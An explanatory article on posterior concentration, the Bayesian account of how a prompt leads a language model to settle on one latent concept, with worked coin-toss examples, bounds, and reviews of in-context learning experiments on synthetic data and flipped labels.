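# Do language models settle on one concept? Posterior concentration as an explanation of how they choose a behaviour

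## What it means for a language model to settle on one concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the network on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its weights so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The starting text is called the prompt.

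A single trained network can translate a letter, continue a legal contract or play a pirate, and the prompt alone can determine which it does. The clearest case is in-context learning, where a model does a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-3. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as true.

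Posterior concentration is one explanation of how a prompt leads a language model to choose a behaviour. On this account, the model has learned many concepts in training, such as tasks, topics, intentions or characters. The prompt is evidence about which of them applies, and it usually favours one so heavily that the others barely affect the output. The explanation's terms come from Bayesian statistics.

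### The output as a weighted average

Xie and colleagues start from an assumption about where text comes from. Each document arises in two steps: a draw of a latent concept, then a draw of words from the distribution that belongs to that concept. "Latent" means that nobody observes the concept directly. If a model has learned the statistics of such documents, the probability it gives to a continuation y after a prompt x is

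p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) · p(c | x), summed over all concepts c.

Each term is a prediction under one concept times the weight of that concept. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution. The weights p(c | x) are the posterior, the probability of each concept after the prompt, and Bayes' rule supplies them:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / p(x).

Here p(c) is the prior, the probability of the concept before the prompt, and p(x | c) is the likelihood, the probability that the concept would produce the prompt. Dividing by p(x) makes the weights add up to 1.

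Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, point out that "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". Suppose that there are only three concepts, one each for texts that give people's nationality, occupation or character, and that the prompt is "Isaac Newton was English. Albert Einstein was". Suppose also that the rest of the prompt fits all three concepts equally well, so only the word "English" separates them. The numbers below are invented.

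| Concept | Prior | Likelihood of "English" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of "German" next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.972 | 0.90 |
| Occupation | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Character | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

Occupation has the highest prior, but the word "English" is eighty times more likely under nationality than under occupation, so nationality has the higher posterior. Averaging the last column, weighted by the posterior, gives "German" a probability of 0.875. Without the sentence about Newton, the posterior would equal the prior, and the probability of "German" would be only 0.282.

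The training loss gives a reason to expect a trained network to produce this average. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. Averaged over the training distribution, the loss is a constant plus a measure of mismatch between the network's distribution and the true one, and the mismatch is zero only when the two are equal. For text that arises in the two steps above, the true distribution of the next token is the posterior predictive. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make this argument in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* and add that it holds exactly only with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation. A real network approximates the average, and it need not contain a list of concepts or a step that applies Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" because the network learns the inference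 once, during training, and reuses it on every prompt.

### The claim, and a bound on the error

How many concepts matter depends on the size of their weights, which the formula does not specify. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same mixture and interprets it as output from several latent concepts "rather than from a single dominant one". Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, takes the opposite view and describes the joint distribution of texts and intentions as "heavily peaked".

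The concentration claim is that for most prompts one weight, w, is close to 1. The sum then nearly equals the prediction of the top concept alone.

How near depends only on w. Write M for the model's output distribution, T for the top concept's own distribution, and R for the average prediction of all the other concepts, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. Then

M = wT + (1 − w)R, and so M − T = (1 − w)(R − T).

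The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. It is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions can give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. The distance between M and T is therefore (1 − w) times the distance between R and T, and since the latter cannot exceed 1,

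distance(M, T) ≤ 1 − w.

If w is 0.99, the output distribution differs from that of the top concept by at most 0.01. In the Einstein example w is 0.972, so the gap is at most 0.028, and the actual gap for "German" is 0.025.

The outcomes can be whole replies as well as single tokens, with w computed once, from the prompt. The allowance does not grow with the length of the reply. For any yes-or-no question about the reply, such as whether it contains a refusal, the model and the top concept give probabilities within 0.01 of each other. Jiang proved a version of this for a model that matches its training distribution perfectly. Jiao and colleagues added a term for imperfect training, but that term contains the vocabulary size raised to a power greater than the maximum text length. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, no real dataset could make it small, so only the 1 − w part is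 useful in practice.

The bound is weak unless w is close to 1. At w = 0.6, it allows a gap of 0.4 between M and T. Because it limits only the absolute difference, it also does little to rule out rare behaviour. Even when w is 0.99, a reply that the top concept would never produce can still appear in one conversation in a hundred, or ten thousand times in a million. A small gap also doesn't show that w is high, because M and T are close whatever w is if the other concepts predict the same things as the top one.

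### What the concept can be

The algebra doesn't specify what c stands for. In Xie and colleagues' theory, c is a set of parameters that governs how one word leads to another. A Stanford AI Lab post on the theory describes a concept more loosely, as a collection of document-level statistics. A "news topics" concept, for example, includes the words, the layout of an article and the relation between a story and its topic. For Jiang, c is the intention behind a message.

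The latent variable can also be a specific task from the training data. In the linear regression experiments of *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), one reference predictor has a prior over only the M tasks seen in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes similar "memorizing" predictors for sequences whose next symbol depends on the current one. When there are few training tasks and the sequence is long, the posterior of such a predictor can collapse onto the single training task that generated the sequence. Settling on a concept then means picking one task from a fixed list, which is narrower than recognising an abstract rule.

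The concept can also be an author or a character. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats the latent variable as the document's writer, with that writer's beliefs and goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to AI assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data, and that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, refines one of these characters. This account does not require a sharp posterior. After post-training there is still a distribution over possible assistants, and both chance and the conversation so far affect which one appears.

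### Three things that can look alike

A sharp posterior over concepts, a sharp distribution over next tokens, and a single reply that looks definite are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the others.

If a model puts all its posterior on the concept "rolls of a fair die", its next-token distribution is uniform over the six outcomes. Entropy, the standard measure of spread, is the average of −log₂ p over the outcomes, which for a fair die is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. More evidence about the concept could not reduce it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by giving Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, for example one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about a hundred numbers, the model's distribution for the next number closely matched the curve that had produced the list. The example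 curve has an entropy of about 8.7 bits, so a prediction that matches it well must be broad.

Conversely, when the concepts agree, the next word can be nearly certain while the concept remains uncertain. After only the words "Albert Einstein", the three concepts in the table keep their prior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but all of them predict "was" next.

A model's probability for one concept can also be split among several spellings. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, define a concept as an answer together with all the ways of writing it. In one of their examples, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its probability of about one half is divided mainly among the openings "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). A wrong answer that opens with "Mos" has 0.312. A program that always takes the most probable token therefore gives the wrong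 answer, although the right one has more probability in total. Yeom and colleagues estimate a concept's posterior probability by adding up the probabilities of its openings, and prove that this estimate is good when the list of spellings is complete and other answers seldom begin with the same tokens. The second condition can fail, as it does for "Adam", which opens both Adam Smith and Adam Levine, so the token's probability does not show how much belongs to each.

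A single reply is the weakest evidence of the three. In the toy example, a model with only the prior would still answer "German" 28% of the time, and a reader could not tell that answer from the answer of a model that had settled on nationality. For a small demonstration, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with equal numbers of authors who believe one set of propositions, authors who believe another, and authors who believe both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without labelling who had written what. Of the documents the network then produced, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. The even split shows that the network had not settled on a type of author before the first word, but most of the documents read as the work of somebody with consistent beliefs. Each sampled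 token becomes part of the text that the network conditions on, so the words already written narrow down the author as the document goes on.

The posterior can also shift again after it has become sharp. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief state as a probability distribution over concepts at one point in a text, and follows it sentence by sentence. In one story, a model's rating of happiness falls when the hero drops into a hole and recovers with the rescue at the end. Any statement about sharpness therefore needs to specify a position in the text.

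### Measuring sharpness

The simplest measure is w, the posterior mass on the most probable concept. Jiao and colleagues call 1 − w, which appears in the bound above, the ambiguity of the prompt.

The entropy of the posterior, rather than of the output, takes all the weights into account. It is 0 when one concept has all the probability and log₂ K when K concepts share it equally. In the Einstein example it falls from 1.49 bits under the prior to 0.21 bits after the sentence about Newton. Low entropy guarantees a high w, because no concept has more probability than w. The average of −log₂ p is therefore at least −log₂ w, so w is at least 2 to the power of minus the entropy. An entropy of 0.21 bits guarantees a w of at least 0.86, and the true value is 0.972. The two measures can still rank prompts differently. With w at 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits if one rival has the remaining tenth and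 1.47 bits if a thousand rivals share it equally, though the bound on the output is the same. Both measures also depend on how finely the concepts are divided, since splitting the leading concept into two near-duplicates lowers w and leaves the output unchanged.

Some concepts vary continuously, like the bias of a coin. Any exact value then has zero probability, so the natural measure of concentration is the width of the posterior, such as its standard deviation. Suppose that every bias is equally likely at first and that a prompt records 32 tosses with 5 heads. The posterior is then a Beta(6, 28) distribution, with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.176, just as it would be if the posterior sat entirely on that value, so the next-toss prediction cannot reveal the posterior's width, but long continuations can. Aswadi and colleagues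 trained a small network on such sequences, had it continue this prompt many times, and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. The spread of these shares closely followed the Beta(6, 28) curve.

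## How examples in a prompt single out one concept

Each worked example in a prompt is evidence about the same task. When each example fits the right concept slightly better than it fits a rival, these small advantages multiply, and the rival's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Xie and colleagues used this principle to prove a theorem about in-context learning. Coin tosses show how it works without the complications of language.

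### Evidence from coin tosses

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time, and it is actually biased. A head is 1.4 times as likely from the biased coin as from a fair one (0.7/0.5), and a tail is 0.6 times as likely (0.3/0.5). By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.4, and each tail by 0.6.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A head adds ln 1.4, or 0.336, to the log-odds, and a tail subtracts 0.511. Heads come up 70% of the time, so the average gain per toss is

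0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 nats.

A nat is like a bit, but defined with the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two coins' distributions, which is the expected logarithm of the probability ratio when the data come from the true distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

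The table gives the posterior on the biased coin when the log-odds have grown by exactly the average amount.

| Tosses | Likelihood under the fair coin ÷ likelihood under the biased coin | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, prior of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 84 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.000004 | 0.999996 | 0.996 |

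A low prior delays concentration but doesn't prevent it. If the biased coin has a prior of 0.001, reaching even odds takes 6.9 nats of evidence, or about 84 tosses. Individual runs can also mislead: the biased coin gives six heads or fewer in ten tosses 35% of the time, and any such run favours the fair coin. In runs of fifty tosses, the evidence still favours the fair coin about 8% of the time.

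### Documents, prompts and the mismatch between them

Xie and colleagues model text with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates a chain of hidden states, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it, and each state emits a visible token. In a short biography, the hidden states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the tokens "Einstein", "German" and "physicist". A concept in this theory is a table of transition probabilities, which sets how often a nationality follows a name or an occupation follows a nationality. Each training document keeps one concept throughout, so the training distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

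A prompt, by contrast, contains n examples of k tokens each, followed by a test input. The first k − 1 tokens of an example are its input ("Albert Einstein was") and the last is its output ("German"). All the examples share one concept, but none continues the one before it, and a delimiter such as a line break separates them.

In a biography, an occupation usually follows a nationality, but in the prompt a line break and "Mahatma Gandhi" follow "German". Every join between examples adds a transition like this, which is improbable under the training distribution. The joins act as noise, which may happen to favour a wrong concept. They also prevent direct use of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a standard result on when posteriors narrow, because it typically requires independent data from the model itself.

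The proof therefore needs its own assumptions. The prompt's concept must be among those in the training mixture. The delimiter must not be much more typical of one concept than of another. Every transition must have nonzero probability under the prompt's concept, because a single impossible step would rule that concept out. The network must match the training distribution exactly, so that its output is the posterior predictive distribution.

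### Why rival concepts lose their weight

Write θ* for the concept behind the prompt and θ for a rival. Bayes' rule gives their relative weight:

p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)] · [p(θ) / p(θ*)].

Only the likelihood ratio depends on the prompt. Xie and colleagues take its logarithm and divide by the number of examples:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) · log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)].

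The likelihood ratio is then exp(n · r_n(θ)). For θ* itself it is always 1. If r_n(θ) tends to a negative constant −a, the ratio behaves like exp(−an) and goes to zero. In the coin example, with tosses in place of examples, a is 0.082. When the number of concepts is finite, the posterior weight on θ* is

w = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(n · r_n(θ)) · p(θ)/p(θ*)), summed over the rivals,

and w tends to 1 when every term in the sum vanishes.

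The hard part is to show that r_n has a negative limit. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so the log-likelihood ratio is not a sum of separate contributions, as it would be for independent examples such as coin tosses. The delimiter limits the carry-over because only a few special hidden states can emit it. Xie and colleagues use this to approximate the probability of the prompt by a product over examples, with a bounded error for each. As the number of examples grows, the average log-likelihood ratio per example approaches a value no higher than the errors minus the KL divergence between the prompt's concept and the rival.

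This leads to the distinguishability condition. For every rival θ,

KL_2 + KL_3 + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim.

KL_j is the average divergence between the prompt's and the rival's distributions for the j-th token of an example, given the tokens before it. The term ε_start allows for examples that begin where documents seldom do, and ε_delim allows for differences in how concepts treat delimiters. Longer examples increase the left side but not the right. Both input and output tokens count towards the left side, so the text of a film review can help identify the task even if its label is uninformative.

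The condition can be hard to meet. The term ε_start is the logarithm of 1/c, where c is a lower bound on the probability that θ* assigns to any starting state. With 100 hidden states, c cannot exceed 1/100, so ε_start is at least 4.6 nats. If each token provided as little evidence as a coin toss at 0.082 nats, an example would need at least 57 tokens to meet the condition, even if ε_delim were zero. Concentration can still happen when the condition fails, because both error terms are worst-case bounds.

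The main theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many examples. If every rival concept can be distinguished from the prompt's concept, and the examples start much like the text that follows a delimiter in training documents, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the prompt's concept. The model then has the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed.

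Some rival concepts may be too similar to θ* to meet the condition. Their total divergence from θ* over the k − 1 counted tokens is then no larger than the error terms. When examples are long, the average divergence per token is therefore small, and confusing the concepts adds little error. Xie and colleagues prove this in two settings, one where predictions change smoothly with the concept and one where test inputs vary in length. They say the excess error falls roughly as 1/k, but the function in their bound behaves like a square root near zero, so 1/√k is a better description for long examples. In both settings the posterior can remain spread over many similar concepts, so good answers do not show that it has concentrated.

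### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues made a synthetic dataset called GINC, for "Generative IN-Context learning". Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity tends to stay the same from one state to the next, as a biography stays with one person. The dataset has five concepts with equal priors, which differ in how one property leads to the next. The researchers generated 1,000 documents from a mixture of these concepts, with about 10 million tokens in total, in versions with 50, 100 and 150 distinct symbols.

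They then trained GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Each prompt had between 0 and 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination of number and length. The correct answer was always the most probable output under the prompt's concept, so randomness in the outputs did not limit the accuracy a model could reach.

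In both kinds of network, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 64 examples of 10 tokens, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Parameters | 50 symbols | 100 symbols | 150 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
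| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

Larger transformers mostly did better. With 50 symbols, the 16-layer transformer scored higher than the 12-layer one (84.7 ± 3.4 against 81.2 ± 7.1), although both had the same validation loss. Xie and colleagues suggest that size helps in-context learning beyond its effect on the loss. The evidence for this is modest, because the 95% intervals overlap and the advantage disappears with 150 symbols.

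Three ablations used the 4-layer transformer with 50 symbols. When the training data contained only one concept, extra examples in the prompt did not raise accuracy. When the transitions in the training data were random, in-context learning failed, although the data included every possible transition. These two results support the claim that the mixture of concepts matters and that exposure to varied sequences is not enough. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training.

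GPT-3 has done better on at least one unfamiliar task. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment by Frieda Rong in which the model learned, almost perfectly, an artificial mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a concept may combine many latent variables, so that a model could learn a new task by recombining familiar operations such as swapping labels. That would make the explanation consistent with Rong's result, but it also makes the set of concepts much harder to specify, and the explanation is hard to refute if that set is left unspecified.

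When Xie and colleagues tested all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. In the proof, the probability of a prompt is approximately a product over examples, which doesn't depend on their order. With only four examples, errors in that approximation could explain the differences, or the small transformer could be departing from Bayesian inference. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

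In some settings, such as one with 12 concepts, 100 symbols and more predictable transitions, Xie and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they first added examples and recovered as they added more. They suggest that the prompt's unnatural structure is a distraction at first. This fits the theory, in which a few examples may carry too little signal to outweigh the noise from the joins between examples.

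They also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. It scored 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the short examples gave 69.6%, while using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The model scored higher with longer examples, which fits the prediction that they carry more evidence, but the differences are small.

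All these results measure accuracy, which is only an indirect guide to the posterior, because a model with w at 0.6 can give the same top answer as one with w at 0.99. To succeed in GINC, a model must also infer the current hidden state, and Xie and colleagues attribute the better scores with larger vocabularies to that inference becoming easier. The 4-layer network's 60% accuracy could therefore reflect uncertainty about the state, the concept or both. A more direct test would compare each network's full output distribution with the exact posterior predictive, which anyone who knows the five transition tables can calculate.

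The experiments do not verify the assumption of a perfect fit either. A network can predict documents very well and still handle prompts badly, because prompts are so rare under the training distribution that errors on them add almost nothing to the training loss.

### Finite prompts and imperfect training

Later theory replaced the infinite limit with bounds for a finite number of examples and allowed for imperfect training. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the hidden Markov assumption and showed that a perfectly trained model performs Bayesian model averaging, so its output is the posterior predictive distribution.

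They then bounded the regret, which is the average extra loss compared with the best single concept in hindsight. The argument is short. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole series of answers is a weighted sum over concepts, so it is at least the prior of the true concept times the probability under that concept. Taking negative logarithms, the total loss exceeds the true concept's loss by at most log(1/prior). If the true concept is also the best fit to the answers, the regret over t examples is therefore

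regret ≤ log(1/prior) / t.

For a prior of 0.001, the extra loss is at most 6.9 nats in total, or 0.069 nats per example over 100 examples. The bound applies even when concepts are indistinguishable, so it can't be used to show that the posterior concentrates on one concept. Two concepts with identical predictions would share the posterior however many examples were given, and the extra loss per example would still approach zero.

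For a real network, Zhang and colleagues add a term for training error to their bound. They multiply this term by a constant κ, which limits how much more common any prompt can be in use than in the training data. Prompts that are common in use but very rare in training make κ large and the bound weak. κ therefore measures a problem that Xie and colleagues avoided by assuming a perfect fit.

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) address the posterior more directly. They prove that, with enough examples, the likelihood of the prompt under any wrong concept, divided by its likelihood under the right one, falls below any chosen level with high probability. The number of examples required grows only polynomially with the quantities that make the problem hard. The result covers any mixture that meets their assumptions. It also allows for imperfect training,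 but only if the network's predictions are close to the training distribution after every possible sequence of tokens, a condition that Zhang and colleagues call unrealistic.

Wies and colleagues also assume that the minimum KL divergence between concepts is more than 8 · log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of any token under any concept. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c must be below 1/50,000, so the minimum exceeds 86 nats per example. An example of 50 tokens would have to supply more than 1.7 nats per token. Two concepts that differ only in a one-token label, such as sentiment and inverted sentiment, can't meet this condition, because a single token contributes at most log(1/c). The theorem therefore explains how a model could tell sentiment analysis from translation, but it doesn't cover the choice between a rule and its opposite.

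Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate two levels of uncertainty. In their set-up, each prompt belongs to a family of regression tasks, such as linear functions, and then to one particular function within the family. They split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and more training can reduce it. Only more examples in the prompt can reduce the posterior variance, which is the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty.

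If each new example favours the true family by at least a fixed amount on average, the posterior over task families concentrates exponentially fast on the true one. Uncertainty about the particular function within that family remains, at a level that depends on how hard the family is to learn. In an experiment with linear and non-linear regression, a GPT-2-style transformer closely tracked the ideal predictor, and after a few examples its error approached that of a predictor given the family from the start. The bound on the Bayes gap applies only to a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention. The whole analysis concerns numerical regression, so its application to language remains an analogy.

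### Random labels and flipped labels

Early evidence from large language models came from prompts that contained wrong answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Prompts had 16 examples by default. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. Prompts with random labels still worked much better than prompts with no examples.

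Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the affected set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model scored the label given the input. Removing the pairing of inputs and labels altogether brought performance close to or below that of a prompt without examples.

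These results looked like support for the theory of Xie and colleagues. The Stanford AI Lab post, which draws on both projects, points out that ordinary supervised learning does badly with random labels because they destroy the relation it is supposed to learn. Bayesian inference over known concepts loses only one source of evidence. The inputs, the set of possible labels and the format can still identify the task, and the model has already learned the correct relation in training. Wies and colleagues formalized the argument by proving that their result still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped.

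However, Bayesian inference predicts robustness to random labels only if the prior for random labelling is also very low. Suppose 95% of labels are correct under the sentiment concept, and another concept assigns labels at random. A prompt with 16 reviews, half of them labelled correctly, is then about 590,000 times as probable under random labelling. An ideal Bayesian model would abandon the sentiment concept unless its prior for random labelling were lower than its prior for sentiment by more than that factor. Such a prior is plausible, since few real documents pair reviews with random verdicts, but the experiment did not measure it. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that models make little use of the labels in a prompt.

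Min and colleagues also reported exceptions. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the model GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that systematically wrong labels substantially reduced classification performance.

Flipped labels make a stronger test, because the prompt then supports a specific alternative, the same task with its answers reversed. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in prompts with 16 examples per class but scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score close to 0%. Small models barely changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed rule. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell to chance level but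 no lower.

The large models therefore did use the relation between inputs and labels, contrary to the broadest reading of the random-label results. A Bayesian account predicts this change when evidence overcomes a low prior. The small models' failure to switch is harder to explain. If labels are 95% reliable, eight reversed examples favour the inverted rule by 19 to the power of 8, or about 17 billion to one. A model that still fails to switch must have an extremely low prior for the inverted rule, treat labels as much less reliable, lack the concept, or depart from Bayesian inference. At 70% reliability, the same eight examples favour the inverted rule by only about 880 to one.

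More recent small models respond to reversed labels, but only partly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. On sentiment tasks, one reversed example lowered scores by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40.

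Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the ordinary meaning of labels, and reports an "override rate" of zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, so on a two-label task it would be zero for any model. Accuracy is more informative, because it would have been close to 90% or 10% if a model had strongly favoured the same rule on every prompt. A score near 47% could mean that the model favoured neither rule strongly, or that it favoured different rules on different prompts. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which is evidence for the ordinary rule.

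Fine-tuning can shift the balance in either direction. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, never fell clearly below chance with reversed labels, though it learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored models' ability to follow reversed labels, although the tuning data contained none. One Bayesian interpretation is that this training raised the prior for unusual relations between inputs and labels, so that a few examples were enough to select one.

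## Laplace's method and when it gives a narrow posterior

The proofs about worked examples mostly concern a list of separate concepts, where the right one can become far more probable than every other. Many features of a text, such as its formality or the share of positive reviews in it, vary by degree instead. A concept of this kind always has alternatives so close to it that no realistic prompt could rule them out, so the important quantity is the width of the posterior. Laplace's method estimates this width. It approximates an integral using the region around the integrand's highest peak, and for a posterior this gives a bell curve whose width is easy to calculate.

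### From a peak to a bell curve

Write θ for a concept that varies continuously and x for the prompt, and let

L(θ) = log p(x | θ) + log p(θ).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to exp(L(θ)). Let θ̂ be the value at which L is highest. The slope of L is zero there, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ H (θ − θ̂)².

H is the curvature at the peak, meaning the second derivative of L with its sign reversed. Taking exponentials gives

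posterior ≈ constant × exp(−½ H (θ − θ̂)²),

which is a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and standard deviation 1/√H. The more sharply L curves at its peak, the narrower the posterior. If θ has several components, H is a matrix and its inverse is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian.

The amount of data enters through H. With n independent observations, the log-likelihood is a sum of n terms, so its curvature is about n times the average curvature per observation, I. The prior adds a term that doesn't grow with n. The width is therefore about

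1/√(nI).

The approximation also improves as n grows. Within a few widths of the peak, θ − θ̂ is of order 1/√n, so the cubic term that the expansion leaves out is of order n · (1/√n)³ = 1/√n, which tends to zero.

### Thirty-five heads in fifty tosses

Suppose that a coin gives 35 heads in 50 tosses and that the prior is flat, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. Then, apart from a constant,

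L(θ) = 35 log θ + 15 log(1 − θ).

The slope of the log posterior, 35/θ − 15/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.7. The curvature there is 35/0.7² + 15/0.3² in magnitude, or about 238, so Laplace's method gives a standard deviation of 1/√238, or about 0.065. The exact posterior is Beta(36, 16), which has a standard deviation of about 0.063.

The table repeats the calculation with more tosses and the same share of heads. Its last column compares just two coins, one fair and one with a bias of 0.7, under equal priors.

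| Tosses | Heads | Exact standard deviation | Laplace's method | Weight of the fair coin ÷ weight of the 0.7 coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 0.0634 | 0.0648 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 350 | 0.0204 | 0.0205 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

A hundred times as many tosses make the continuous posterior only ten times narrower, but they make the fair coin's relative weight negligible. Both effects follow from the same likelihood. Near the peak, the weight of a bias at distance d falls roughly as exp(−nId²/2). At any fixed distance, this is exponential decay in n, as in the exp(n · r_n) argument for separate concepts. But biases within about 1/√n of the peak always keep a substantial share of the weight. At the average rate of evidence, it takes about 56 tosses to favour a 0.7 coin over a fair one by 99 to 1, and about 19,500 to favour it over a 0.69 coin by the same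 margin.

Laplace's method is less reliable away from the peak. After 35 heads in 50 tosses, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.0023 that the coin favours tails, while the Gaussian gives 0.0010. The method also fails when the peak lies at the edge of the possible range. For k heads in n tosses, the Gaussian's variance is k(n − k)/n³, which is zero for 50 heads in 50 tosses, although the exact standard deviation is 0.019. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives this expression as an upper bound on the exact variance, but the bound doesn't hold for very lopsided counts. The paper's weaker bound, 1/(4n), does hold under a flat prior, so the posterior narrows as n grows, whatever the proportion of heads.

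### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Laplace's method is a calculation for one dataset and comes with no guarantee, but the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives one for large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, trace results of this kind back to Laplace in 1820. Bernstein and von Mises proved later versions, and Lucien Le Cam gave the theorem its name in 1953.

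The standard version assumes that the observations are independent and all come from one distribution in the model, with parameter θ₀. It also assumes that the model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, that its predictions change smoothly with them, and that different parameter values give different predictions. The prior must have positive density around θ₀. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the posterior and a Gaussian tends to zero as n grows. This Gaussian is centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Its variance is 1/(nI), where I is now the Fisher information, the expected curvature per observation at θ₀.

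The estimate approaches the true value θ₀, so the posterior ends up narrow and centred near it, and the prior's influence disappears. A range that holds 95% of the posterior probability also contains θ₀ in about 95% of repeated datasets.

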